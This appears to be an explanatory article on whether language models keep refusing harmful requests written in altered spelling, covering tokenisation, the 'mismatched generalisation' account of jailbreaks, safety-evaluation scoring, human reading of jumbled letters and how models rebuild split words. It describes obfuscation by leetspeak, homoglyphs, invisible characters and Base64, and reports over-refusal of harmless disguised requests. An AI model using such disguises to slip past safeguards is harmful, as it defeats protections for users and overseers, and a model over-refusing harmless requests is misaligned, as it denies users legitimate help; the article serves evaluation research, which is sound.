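# Refusal of harmful requests written in scrambled or disguised spelling

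## Refusal training, tokens and the ways spelling can be altered

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing how probable each possible next fragment is, picking one, and repeating. Chatbots run on such models. Their developers train them to decline some requests, such as requests for help with a crime, and researchers call this behaviour refusal. Most of the requests in that training have ordinary spelling, but people also mistype, replace letters with digits as a joke or to get past a word filter, and paste text that contains invisible characters. Some disguise a harmful request in the hope of getting an answer. Altered spelling is the general term for any change to the characters of a text that should leave its meaning recoverable. Whether a model still refuses a harmful request after such a change depends on how it learned to refuse and on what the altered text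 looks like when it reaches the model.

### How a model learns to refuse

Training has two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of web pages, papers and code. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions, and to refuse some of them. Refusal comes almost entirely from post-training: *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a work on multilingual safety training, found that models fresh from pretraining refuse next to nothing, while the versions with instruction training refuse reliably. (They also refuse more harmless requests than before, a side effect known as over-refusal.)

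Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests, attach a good answer to each, and adjust the model until it gives those answers a high probability. For many harmful requests, the good answer is a refusal. Later stages may train the model on pairs of better and worse answers, or reward good answers it generates itself. The list of requests is finite at every stage, and some developers publish theirs. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model of that name, developers fine-tuned the smaller reasoning version on 2,268,468 prompts. About 4% of these (89,642) came from safety collections, and not all of those call for a refusal. Pretraining had covered 5.9 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models take as input.

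*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes the typical refusal as a fixed apology followed by a statement of inability, and finds that models' answers to harmful instructions resemble one another significantly more than their answers to normal ones. It also compares three outputs a model might learn: one fixed refusal, one fixed sentence that was fluent but irrelevant, and a safety answer written for each request. Learning the fixed refusal looked much like learning the irrelevant sentence. This suggests that training attaches refusal to certain inputs as a special case, rather than teaching models a broad skill of judging requests.

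A few refusal examples can still have a large effect. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, removing 81 refusal examples from the training mix cut the rate at which the agent avoided attacks from 66.30% to 13.00%. This result doesn't show how far refusal extends to requests that look different from the training examples.

### From letters to tokens

Before a language model processes text, a tokeniser normally cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each token with a number. The model then looks up a learned vector for each number, so it does not receive the letters themselves. Many tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, a data compression method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to split words into smaller units. The paper's toy example builds a vocabulary from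 the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider".

1. Write every word as single characters, with a mark for the end of the word: l o w ·, l o w e s t ·, n e w e r ·, w i d e r ·.
2. Count each pair of neighbours. The pair "r ·" occurs twice, in "newer" and "wider", and no pair occurs more often (several tie). Join it into one symbol, "r·".
3. Count again and join again. The next three merges give "lo", then "low", then "er·".
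4. Stop after a number of merges fixed in advance. The vocabulary now holds the original characters plus one new symbol for each merge.

To tokenise a new word, the program splits it into characters and applies the same merges in the same order. "Lower" was not among the four words, but it becomes two tokens, "low" and "er·". Swapping its last two letters gives "lowre", which becomes four tokens, "low", "r", "e" and the end mark. The first three letters still merge into "low", but no other merge applies because the "e" no longer comes before the "r" and the "r" no longer ends the word.

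Real vocabularies come from far more text, and common words end up as single tokens. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of fourteen tokenisers, gives the example of "doctor" mistyped as "doctro". The tokenisers of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.2 both have a single token for "doctor", but GPT-4o's splits the typo into "doct" and "ro", and Llama's splits it into "do", "ct" and "ro". Inserting one letter can also produce misleading fragments. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is a single token, but "youneg" splits into "you" and "neg", neither of which relates to youth.

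Tokenisers also split correctly spelled words. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives the example of "bury", which reaches one model as "b" and "ury". Capitals, spaces and punctuation also affect which tokens a word becomes. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) wrote "strawberry" in sixteen such variants, all correctly spelled, and GPT-4's tokeniser needed 22 distinct tokens to cover them. Models therefore have to reassemble words from fragments all the time, a process called word recovery. Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced it in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, in cases such as "table" arriving as "ta" and "ble". Altered spelling requires more word recovery, from less familiar fragments.

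### One sentence, six alterations

The sentence "The museum opens at nine." can stand for any request.

- Letter transposition swaps letters within a word, here only the inner ones: "The muesum oepns at nnie."
- Leetspeak puts digits or symbols in place of letters they resemble: "Th3 mus3um 0p3ns 4t n1n3."
- Homoglyphs are characters from another alphabet that look the same as the ones they replace. In "Thе musеum оpеns аt ninе." every "e", "o" and "a" is Cyrillic.
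- Invisible characters take up no width on the screen. If each dot in "The mus·eum op·ens at ni·ne." were a zero-width space, the sentence would look untouched.
- Vowel removal leaves the consonants: "Th msm pns t nn."
- A full encoding rewrites everything by rule. Base64, which programmers use to send data through channels that accept only plain text, turns each group of three bytes into four characters: "VGhlIG11c2V1bSBvcGVucyBhdCBuaW5lLg=="

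The table shows how much of the original each alteration keeps. The last row describes one that changes the tokens but not the spelling.

| Alteration | Letter identities | Letter order | Visual appearance | Token sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner letters transposed | yes | partly | mostly | no |
| Leetspeak | partly | yes | roughly | no |
| Homoglyphs | to the eye only | yes | yes | no |
| Invisible characters | yes | yes | yes | no |
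| Vowels removed | consonants only | yes, for what is left | partly | no |
| Base64 | no | no | no | no |
| Same string, different division | yes | yes | yes | no |

Every row changes the token sequence, at least for the words it alters, so a change that looks small to a reader may not be small to a tokeniser. The homoglyph sentence looks identical to the original, but a computer stores a Cyrillic "е" under a different code from a Latin "e", so the merges that build "museum" are not applied. GPT-4's tokeniser handles runs of digits separately, in groups of up to three, as Altıntaş and colleagues explain, so it has to split "mus3um" around the "3".

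How strange the text looks also doesn't show how much information it has lost. Base64 looks the strangest of the six but loses nothing, since a short calculation restores the sentence exactly. Removing the vowels leaves something that looks more like English, but "nn" could be "nine" or "noon", so even a skilled reader can't tell when the museum opens.

### Changing the string and changing its division

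A tokeniser normally divides a given string in one particular way, called the canonical tokenisation, but other divisions are usually possible. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, give the example of "probable", which can reach the model as a single token or, if the vocabulary contains both pieces, as "prob" followed by "able". Every byte of the text stays the same. A typo changes the string itself, and the tokeniser then gives the new string its own canonical tokenisation.

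*Broken Tokens?* (2025) uses a pair of harmless examples to distinguish unusual tokenisation from misspelling. "Farmer" split into single-letter tokens is spelled correctly but divided unusually, while "Farme" tokenised in the normal way is simply misspelled. Someone typing into a chat window controls only the text. Changing the tokenisation alone requires direct access to the model's input, which anyone running an open model on their own machine has.

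Experiments on misspelling need this distinction because a typo usually changes both the letters and the number of tokens. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* separated the two effects by splitting correctly spelled text into as many tokens as the misspelled version had. Any remaining difference between the two versions is hard to attribute to the number of tokens.

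### Mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known account of why refusal might fail on unusual text. Pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so a model can end up able to handle kinds of input on which it was not trained to refuse. The paper's term for this is mismatched generalisation. In its experiments, on models that are now long out of date, harmful requests in unusual forms sometimes got answers where the plain versions got refusals.

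They also argued that making models larger would not solve the problem and might make it worse. A more capable model can read more kinds of strange text, and more of these will fall outside its safety training unless that training expands at the same pace. They therefore called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Under the hypothesis, altered spelling leads to a harmful answer only when the model can recover the meaning and the input lies outside what its refusal training covers. If this is right, harmful answers should be most common when the spelling is moderately altered, so that it differs from the training examples but the model can still read it. With heavier alteration, the model can't understand the request well enough to comply. The amount of alteration that produces the most harmful answers will vary between models,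 because some read altered spelling better than others.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found that refusal learned in text does not always carry over when a language model controls a robot. The study was small, with one wording per task, but it suggests that the gap between what a model can do and where it has learned to refuse is not limited to 2023 models or unusual characters.

### Four outcomes

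When a harmful request arrives in altered spelling, the result can be any of the following.

- Informed refusal: the model recovers the request and declines because of what it asks for.
- Refusal of the format: the model declines because the text looks odd, and would decline a harmless request in the same spelling.
- Comprehension failure: the answer shows that the model did not recover the request.
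- Harmful compliance: the answer gives usable help with the request.

Published scoring schemes classify responses slightly differently. Wei and colleagues labelled them as refusals, on-topic answers or unclear, and counted misunderstandings as unclear. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) gives comprehension failure its own label, alongside harmful compliance, safe response and "indeterminate" (for empty or garbled output). But it counts a bare "I cannot help with that" as a safe response, whether the model understood and refused the request or only refused the format. Maddula acknowledges that such a reply does not show whether the model recovered the full meaning.

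Many safety tests measure only the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. Suppose three models each receive 100 harmful requests in leetspeak and each gives usable help twice. Model A reads the other 98 correctly and declines them. Model B declines any request with digits inside its words. Model C misreads the 98 and answers the wrong questions. All three score 2%, but B is useless to anyone who writes harmless questions in leetspeak, and C scores low because it reads leetspeak poorly, which may well change in the next version. Counting refusals would distinguish C from the other two, but A and B would still have the same score. To tell A from B, a tester has to send harmless requests in the same spelling, which A answers and B refuses.

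Maddula put 300 harmful requests to five small open-weight models, first in plain text and then in several altered forms. In leetspeak with some emojis added, harmful compliance fell from 22.87% to 2.40%, apparently mostly because the models misunderstood the requests. Of the 343 answers that had given harmful help in plain text, 242 became comprehension failures and only 67 became safe responses. An automated judge assigned these labels, and it labelled answers as comprehension failures more readily than a human checker did, so the true share of misreadings may be somewhat lower.

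*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains an example of the confusion between A and B. The paper tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on requests written in homoglyphs, inside a template that announced the encoding. The model refused 99 of 100 harmful requests, a better result than the 92 it refused in plain text. But it also refused 99 of 100 harmless requests on matching themes, compared with 10 in plain text. The harm gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on matched harmless ones, therefore fell from 0.82 to zero.

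## How people read jumbled and substituted letters

In the early 2000s a short text about "resarceh at Cmabrigde Uinervtisy" spread across the internet. It claimed that the order of the letters in a word hardly matters to a reader, and most people could read it although nearly every long word was jumbled. The research was a hoax, but Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) tested the claim in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*. They tracked the eye movements of thirty University of Durham students reading eighty sentences. They transposed letters in all the content words longer than four letters, about 40% of the words.

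The students read 255 words a minute with normal spelling. Swapping inner letters ("The boy cuold not slove the probelm") slowed them to 227, swapping letters at the end ("coudl", "sloev") to 189, and swapping letters at the beginning ("oculd", "oslve") to 163. Their eyes also stopped more often, 13.0 times per sentence in the hardest condition compared with 10.4 for normal spelling, and each stop lasted longer.

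The hoax was partly right, since the students answered questions about the sentences with high accuracy, though half of them reported a few words they had not understood. Rayner and colleagues think their figures understate how much jumbling slows reading, because more than half the words kept their normal spelling. They also mention earlier work in which words were harder to read when a swap crossed the boundary between two parts of the word. For example, "susnhine" is harder than "sunhsine" because it mixes a letter of "sun" with a letter of "shine".

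Replacing letters slows reading much more than moving them does. In a 1975 experiment reported by Rayner and colleagues, Rayner and Kaiser measured reading time as a multiple of the time for normal text.

| Letters replaced in "problem" | By similar-looking letters | By dissimilar letters |
|---|---|---|
| Inner | 2 times (pncblem) | 3 times (prkylem) |
| Final | 2 times (problnc) | 3 times (problky) |
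| Initial | 2.5 times (qroblem) | 4 times (fyoblem) |

Comprehension also suffered, except when the replacements were similar-looking inner letters. The two experiments were thirty years apart and may have altered different shares of the text, so the multiples are not strictly comparable with the Durham figures, but these differences don't easily explain a gap between 1.12 and 2 or 3. Readers evidently need the right letters and can't guess the words from context alone, but the position of the letters matters much less.

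### The transposed-letter effect

Psychologists often study single strings because the context in a sentence makes it hard to tell how much readers rely on the letters. In a lexical decision task, participants see a string on a screen and press one key if it is a word and another if it is not. They take longer to reject JUGDE than JUPTE and more often mistake JUGDE for a word, although both strings differ from JUDGE only in the third and fourth positions. *Do Grading Gray Stimuli Help to Encode Letter Position?* (Perea, Baciero and colleagues, 2021) defines this difference in speed and errors as the transposed-letter effect.

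Many experiments add a technique called masked priming, which Adelman and Trifonova (2026), in *Orthographic codes in visual word recognition*, describe as the main source of evidence in the field. A row of hash signs appears, then a string called the prime for around 40 or 50 milliseconds, then the target word, which covers the prime. The participant decides whether the target is a word. If the decision comes faster than it does after an unrelated prime, the prime has presumably started the process of recognising the target. "Jugde" speeds up the response to JUDGE more than "jupte" does. (The effect changes direction between the two tasks. Resemblance to a real word makes a nonword harder to reject, but it makes a prime more helpful.)

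The effect also appears in ordinary reading. In *Flexible letter-position coding in Chinese-English L2 bilinguals*, Man, Parker and Taylor (2024) tracked the eyes of 54 native Chinese speakers as they read English sentences containing "cheaply", "chepaly" or "chegely". The readers spent longest on the version with replaced letters, less on the one with transposed letters and least on the real word. They took longer on "chepaly" than on "cheaply" even in the early measures of reading time, so they noticed the order of the letters while tolerating errors in it.

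### Models of letter position

An account of word recognition has to explain why JUGDE looks so similar to JUDGE, and how people still tell "trail" from "trial". In the models below, readers compare the string on the page with words in memory. The models differ in what counts as a match.

McClelland and Rumelhart's 1981 interactive activation model gives every letter a numbered slot, and a letter counts only if it is in the same slot in both strings. Osth and Zhang (2023), in *Integrating word-form representations with global similarity computation in recognition memory*, write the score as the number of matching slots divided by the length of the longer string. JUGDE and JUPTE both have J, U and E in the right slots, so each scores 3/5 against JUDGE. Fixed slots therefore predict no transposed-letter effect. They also do badly with missing letters. "degn" is a better prime for DESIGN than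 "dewvgn" is, although "degn" scores only 2/6 and "dewvgn" scores 4/6.

Open bigrams represent a word by its pairs of letters in order, whether or not the letters are adjacent, instead of by each letter's absolute position. JUDGE has ten: JU, JD, JG, JE, UD, UG, UE, DG, DE and GE. JUGDE has all of these except DG, which becomes GD, so it scores 9/10. JUPTE has only JU, JE and UE, so it scores 3/10. A widely used version by Grainger and van Heuven leaves out pairs with more than two letters between them, which removes JE and changes the scores to 8/9 and 2/9. Open bigrams also explain why "tbl" works as a prime for TABLE, since all three of its pairs occur in the word.

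The overlap model, by Gomez, Ratcliff and Perea (2008), goes back to slots but makes them blurry. Each letter of the stored word spreads over nearby positions in a bell curve centred on its true place. If a letter belongs in position *l* and turns up in position *k*, its match is the part of the curve that lies over *k*:

$$m = \Phi\left(\frac{k+0.5-l}{\sigma_l}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{k-0.5-l}{\sigma_l}\right)$$

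Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution (the share of a standard bell curve to the left of a point) and σ is the width of the blur. A letter that is not in the stored word scores zero. The blur grows from left to right:

$$\sigma_l = d\,(1 - e^{-(l-0.5)/r})$$

Osth and Zhang give the best-fitting values from the original work as *d* = 1.544 and *r* = 1.094. With these values, the width is 0.57 for the first letter of JUDGE and 1.52 for the fifth. Adding up the matches and dividing by five gives 0.35 for JUDGE against itself (less than 1, because each letter's curve spills beyond its own position), 0.33 for JUGDE and 0.24 for JUPTE. JUGDE, which swaps two letters, scores about 94% of what the correct spelling does, and JUPTE, which replaces them, scores about 69%.

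The same arithmetic shows that the basic model accounts for the difficulty of initial transpositions but not final ones. Swapping the first two letters, as in UJDGE, gives 0.24, as low as replacing two inner letters. This fits the Durham experiment, where initial transpositions made text much harder to read. But swapping the last two, as in JUDEG, gives 0.33, no worse than an inner swap, and the Durham students found final transpositions clearly harder than inner ones. The model counts positions only from the left, so it gives the last letter no special role. Osth and Zhang address this by giving the first and last letters adjustable weights, and they also try a version that counts from both ends.

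| Matching rule, against JUDGE | JUGDE | JUPTE |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed slots | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| Open bigrams, all pairs | 9/10 | 3/10 |
| Open bigrams, at most two letters between | 8/9 | 2/9 |
| Overlap model (JUDGE itself scores 0.35) | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Spatial coding, a model by Davis, compares how far each letter has moved. Between JUGDE and JUDGE, the shifts are 0, 0, 1, −1 and 0. The model places a curve around each shift, adds the curves and uses the height of the peak as the match score, so letters that moved by similar amounts produce a higher peak. JUPTE contributes only three curves, because P and T have no counterpart in JUDGE. Each letter of the stored word can match at most one letter on the page, and any surplus letter lowers the score.

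The Bayesian Reader, by Norris, treats reading as inference from noisy evidence. Its rule is Bayes's theorem:

$$P(\text{word} \mid \text{evidence}) = \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{word})\,P(\text{word})}{\sum_{w} P(\text{evidence} \mid w)\,P(w)}$$

P(word) reflects how common the word is. The reader gathers evidence as a stream of samples from the page, and in later versions of the model a sample from one position also counts partly towards neighbouring positions. The first few samples of JUGDE therefore fit JUDGE quite well, while a P or a T is evidence against it. As samples accumulate, the probabilities shift towards the string actually shown. This would explain why a jumbled string can pass for the word when it is a prime lasting 40 milliseconds, but usually can't when it stays on the screen.

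Adelman's LTRS model (letters in time and retinotopic space) also depends on time, but the reader picks up pieces of correct information in random order. A prime helps for as long as the pieces gathered so far are compatible with the target.

These models are hard to choose between because they often make similar predictions. Davis and Lupker (2017), in *A backwards glance at words*, note that open-bigram models and models with overlapping letter positions tend to give similar match values, and so predict similar priming. One difference is that in an open-bigram model the letters XY activate the bigram XY but never YX, whereas a model with overlapping positions counts reversed letters as a partial match.

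Adelman and Trifonova compared repeated letters with unique ones. Deleting an E from REJECTS ("rjects") leaves a second E, while deleting the T ("rejecs") leaves no T. Spatial coding treats repeated and unique letters the same way, so it predicts no difference between them. LTRS predicts a difference when a letter is inserted but not when one is deleted. In masked priming with lexical decision, people responded faster after primes that had lost a repeated letter than after primes that had lost a unique one, and the type of inserted letter made no difference. When participants had to judge whether two strings were the same, only the type of inserted letter mattered. Spatial coding fits neither result, and LTRS fits only the second. Adelman and Trifonova conclude that the two tasks may differ in their demands, mechanisms or representations, which would make it harder to infer a single letter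 code from priming data.

### Letter identity, leetspeak and distorted shapes

All these rules assume that the reader has already identified the letters. Skilled readers do this across fonts and cases. Kinoshita, Robidoux and colleagues (2015) report in *Context-dependent similarity effects in letter recognition* a general consensus that word recognition uses abstract letter identities, so "g" and "G" lead to the same internal unit. The classic evidence is a priming experiment by Bowers, Vigliocco and Haan, in which a lower-case prime helped the upper-case target about equally whether the word looked much the same in both cases ("kiss" and "KISS") or different ("edge" and "EDGE").

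This is compatible with how people read leetspeak, even though a digit can stand for a letter only by looking like it. Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras (2008), in *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5*, found that the prime M4T3R14L sped up the recognition of MATERIAL almost as much as the word itself did. M5T6R28L, whose digits do not resemble the letters they replace, helped little more than a prime with the wrong letters. Once a reader has learned the forms of A, each is equally good evidence for an A, but a 4 works only if the reader mistakes it for one of those forms.

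If resemblance alone matters, a similar-looking letter should work as well as a similar-looking digit. Kinoshita, Robidoux and colleagues (*Visual similarity effects on masked priming*, 2013) tested this on 37 students with 120 seven-letter words. They replaced at least three letters in each prime and showed it in capitals for 40 milliseconds before the target appeared in lower case. The table gives the mean response times for all the words, with "abandon" as the example.

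| Prime | Replacement | Response time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| ABANDON | none | 504 |
| 484NDON | similar digits | 509 |
| HRHNDON | similar letters | 519 |
| DWDNDON | dissimilar letters | 527 |
| 676NDON | dissimilar digits | 530 |
| PRODUCT | unrelated word | 557 |

Similar digits did practically as well as the correct letters, but similar letters had no reliable advantage over dissimilar ones. When the students glimpsed single characters in a separate test, they confused the chosen letters and digits with the originals about equally often, so the digits' advantage was not because 4 looks more like A than H does.

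Kinoshita and colleagues explain the result by competition between possible readings of a character. When an H replaces an A, readers identify it as an H, so the A gets no support. When a 4 replaces an A, readers are not considering digits, because every target in the task consists of letters, and A is the best remaining candidate. On this account, the advantage of leetspeak should shrink where real digits are likely, as in a list of part numbers. The advantage also depends on visual resemblance, which a language model does not get from its numbered tokens.

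The result for similar letters is less certain. Other experiments changed only one letter and did find a benefit, as "dentjst" was a better prime for DENTIST than "dentgst". In the 1975 reading experiment, replacing inner letters with similar-looking ones doubled reading time, while replacing them with dissimilar ones tripled it. Perhaps readers can reconsider a letter when they have a whole sentence and no time limit, but not in 40 milliseconds.

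People can also read letters that don't closely resemble any standard form. *Breaking the boundaries* (2023), a study of joined letters, gives the examples of poor handwriting and CAPTCHAs, the warped words that websites have used to tell people from programs. It explains this ability with a model of the visual system in which successive layers of neurons detect simple features, then letters, then words, and the letter layers tolerate some distortion.

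### A code built from letter shapes

The models of letter position mostly ignore what letters look like. In *A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex*, Agrawal, Hari and Arun (2020) asked how far appearance alone could explain how people read jumbled words. They started with a task that requires no reading. Sixteen people saw an array of sixteen characters, fifteen identical, and indicated which side held the odd one out. Searches took longer when the characters looked similar, so the researchers took one divided by the search time as the visual distance between two characters. They used these distances to build ten artificial neurons, each with a fixed response to every letter.

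They then assumed that a neuron's response to a pair of letters is a weighted sum of its responses to each:

$$r_{AB} = w_1 r_A + w_2 r_B$$

If the two weights were equal, AB and BA would produce the same response and be indistinguishable. If the weights differ slightly, AB and BA produce similar but distinguishable responses, and a string with a different letter produces a less similar one. This accounts for the transposed-letter effect without bigrams or numbered slots.

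In a search task with 49 letter pairs, the model's predictions correlated with the measured distances at 0.85, close to the 0.90 that the consistency of the data allowed. Its errors were no larger on common pairs such as TH than on rare ones. If the visual system had special detectors for common pairs, a model without them should have done worse on those pairs. Familiarity did have an effect, since people told AB from BA faster when the letters were upright than when they were upside down, but telling AA from BB was equally easy either way. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that experience makes the weights more unequal, which makes differences in letter order easier to see.

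The researchers tested reading with a lexical decision task of 450 words and 450 nonwords. As expected, people took longer to reject jumbled words that stayed close to the original, such as PENICL. The researchers fitted the model to half the participants and used it to predict the response times of the other half. The correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.33 for the number of edits separating the two strings and 0.35 for a set of frequency measures. Part of that advantage came from refitting the weights to this task. With weights from a visual search experiment, the correlation was 0.39. Response times for real words depended mainly on how common the word was (people recognized MUSIC faster than MALICE), which letter shapes can't explain.

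Agrawal and colleagues also scanned the brains of 17 people as they decided whether strings of letters were words. Among the regions examined, only the lateral occipital region, which responds to the shapes of objects, had activity patterns that matched the visual distances between strings. In the visual word form area, a region that responds selectively to written words, overall activity rose with the time people needed to decide. The researchers infer that the letter code is in the lateral occipital region and that the comparison with known words happens in the visual word form area. But the match in the lateral occipital region was weak (a correlation of 0.16) and no stronger than that region's match with the meanings of the words.

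A weighted sum doesn't explain how a reader knows which letter is first when a word can appear anywhere in the field of view. Agrawal and Dehaene (2024), in *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*, looked for a possible mechanism in image-recognition networks whose layers roughly correspond to stages of the primate visual system. They trained the networks on 1,000 kinds of object, then added 1,000 written words in varying fonts, cases, sizes and positions. The version trained on French words identified 88.2% of its test words.

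They then examined the units that responded more to words than to other images. In the first layer, all of these units responded to a letter at a fixed place in the image. In the last layer before the output, 83.1% responded to a letter at a certain place in the word, such as first or second from last, wherever the word appeared in the image. The middle layers contained units that detect a letter with a blank space on one side, which Agrawal and Dehaene call space bigrams. When they put spaces between all the letters of a string, these units also responded to letters in the middle, because those letters now had a space beside them. Later layers combine many space bigrams into detectors for the first or last letter. The same space bigrams inhibit the detectors for middle letters, which keeps those detectors from responding to letters at the ends.

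The detectors were precise near both edges of a word and vaguer in the middle, which would explain why readers tolerate inner transpositions best. This pattern also gives a reason for the last letter to matter, which the basic overlap model lacked. But the networks only learned to sort pictures into words, so their success shows only that a brain could work this way. Agrawal and Dehaene think a thorough test will need recordings from many individual neurons in human readers.

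### Perception or a later code

The main dispute about letter position is over the stage at which the flexibility arises. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe two accounts in *Exploring the Character Transposition Effect and Locus in Chinese Word Recognition*. The perceptual account, which includes the overlap model, holds that the eye and early visual system locate letters imprecisely, as they would any row of objects. The orthographic account, which includes open bigrams, holds that the flexibility comes from a code for written words that people acquire as they learn to read.

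If general visual noise makes people miss swapped letters, it should make them miss swapped digits and symbols just as often. In *Evidence for Letter-Specific Position Coding Mechanisms* (2013), Massol, Duñabeitia and colleagues asked 32 people whether two six-character strings were identical. Participants missed swaps of neighbouring characters more often than replacements. The difference in error rates was 33 percentage points for consonants, 22 for digits and 16 for symbols. None of the strings were words, so word recognition can't explain the difference. But an earlier experiment with masked primes found similar effects for all types of character, so the result may depend on the task.

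Another approach is to give readers extra cues to letter order. Perea, Baciero and colleagues printed strings in graded shades of grey, each letter darker than the one before, and the transposed-letter effect stayed the same. They take this as support for an orthographic code. However, readers also recognized real words slightly more slowly with the shading, in 657 milliseconds rather than 639, so it may have hindered them more than it helped. The researchers also describe earlier experiments in which highlighting the critical letters, or showing letters one at a time, reduced the effect without removing it, which suggests that perception contributes to it.

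Braille is read without vision. An early study found no transposed-letter effect in braille readers when the swapped letters were not neighbours (CHOLOCATE), which seemed to strongly support a perceptual explanation. Baciero, Gomez and colleagues (2022), in *Raeding with the fingres*, repeated the test with neighbouring letters. Their twelve fluent braille readers correctly rejected 97.7% of the strings with replaced letters but only 83.9% of those with transposed ones. Poor visual localisation therefore cannot fully explain the effect, although the effect does seem to cover a shorter distance between letters when people read by touch.

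Researchers have also compared the two halves of the visual field, reasoning that the right hemisphere specialises in visual form and the left in language. The results conflict. According to Song and colleagues, a study of Spanish found the effect mainly in the left hemisphere, and one of Korean syllables found it stronger in the right. They found no difference between the hemispheres in their own experiment, in which 97 Chinese second-graders saw two-character words with the characters reversed.

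Many researchers now combine the two accounts. *Effects of horizontal displacement and inter-character spacing on transposed-character effects* (2022) describes one such model, in which the reader first registers roughly where each character is relative to where the eyes are looking, then converts these locations into an order that does not depend on gaze. Both steps allow some flexibility, so a model of this kind can fit almost any of the results above. It will be hard to refute until someone specifies how much each step contributes.

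## How a language model rebuilds words from fragments

A language model starts from one vector per token, not from the shapes of letters as a person does. If "table" is split into the tokens "ta" and "ble", neither token's vector represents a piece of furniture. The model has to rebuild "table" from the two vectors before it can use the word or refuse a request that depends on it.

Almost all large language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of similar layers. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's learned vector. Every layer adds to this stream in two steps. First, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, through several "heads" that each pick out different information. Then a feed-forward block processes each token's stream separately. Because attention only uses earlier tokens, when "table" is split into "ta" and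 "ble", "ta" receives no information from "ble", and the model can combine the fragments into a word only at the last one.

### Finding whole words inside the model

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for rebuilt words in Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers. They randomly split words that the model normally receives as single tokens into two to five tokens each, so that "cats" might become "ca" and "ts". After every layer, they checked which vector in the model's vocabulary was closest to the last fragment's stream. The closest vector was that of the intact word for more than 80% of the words around layer 15, and for 93.2% in at least one layer. The share falls in later layers, possibly because those layers are predicting the next token instead.

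Many words are always split into several tokens and have no vector of their own to compare with. For these, the researchers wrote a new prompt asking the model to repeat a word twice, and put the last fragment's stream in the word's place. With streams from layers 5 to 7, Llama wrote out the full word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input during training. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's stream produced the full word.

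To find out which part of the model rebuilds words, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleted the feed-forward outputs that resembled the whole word. Recovery of the whole word fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of outputs at random had little or no effect. The deletions also made Llama worse at naming the capitals of countries whose names were split in two. Its accuracy fell from 88% to 74% after random deletions, and to 41% after deletion of the outputs that carried the country's name.

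Attention from the last fragment to the earlier ones was strong in the first two or three layers and then dropped sharply. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that attention gathers the fragments and the feed-forward blocks then retrieve the word from a kind of internal dictionary.

### Swapping activations between words

Busigin and Pinter located both steps more precisely in the same model. They measured each split word's "canonicity", the cosine similarity between its vector near the end of the model and the vector of the intact word. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Canonicity tracks behaviour well. The model's top prediction for the next token was the same as for the intact word 78% of the time among the highest-scoring fifth of splits, and 24% among the lowest fifth.

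Llama can rebuild a word from some splits but not others. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", Llama predicts continuations such as "technology", as it does after the intact word. When the word is split into "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

Busigin and Pinter then paired words that share a fragment but differ in how well the model rebuilds them.

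| Division | Shared fragment | Canonicity |
|---|---|---|
| po + or | or | 0.91 |
| err + or | or | 0.48 |
| fo + lder | fo | 0.94 |
| fo + od | fo | 0.51 |

The researchers mainly used activation patching. They ran the model on "po" plus "or" and saved one component's output at the last fragment. Then they ran it on "err" plus "or", replaced that component's output with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the final vector now resembled "poor", the component must have carried information that the model needs to build "poor". They measured how much of the gap between the two runs the swap closed, where 0% means the swap changed nothing and 100% means the vector matched "poor" as well as it did in the original run.

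"Poor" and "error" both end in the fragment "or", so any difference between them at that position must come from the earlier fragment, through attention. Across 6,409 such pairs, swapping the attention output of the second layer (Layer 1 in the paper, which counts from zero) closed 53% of the gap between the two words, more than swapping any other single component. The same swap between ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" closed only 6.2%, compared with 50.8% for split words on a comparable measure. Attention in this layer therefore matters much more for joining fragments than for ordinary neighbouring words.

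"Folder" and "food" share their first fragment, so attention delivers nearly the same information in both cases, and swapping its output closed 1% of the gap. Swapping the output of the feed-forward block in the same layer closed 53%. This supports the idea that attention passes on which fragment came before, and the feed-forward block combines that with the last fragment.

Three heads supply most of the signal from attention, but their output points only faintly towards the intact word's vector, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. When Busigin and Pinter gradually increased the feed-forward output from zero, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95 at normal strength, then declined beyond it. They take the lack of a sudden jump as evidence against a dictionary lookup of the kind Kaplan and colleagues proposed. Canonicity was still 0.78 without the feed-forward output, which suggests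 that other parts of the model also contribute.

The model needs a few more layers to rebuild words split into more fragments. Two-fragment words closed 80% of the gap by the third layer, and six-fragment words by the seventh. The middle fragments help by relaying information from the first one. Replacing their activations with those from a failed run lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-fragment words and 21% in five-fragment words.

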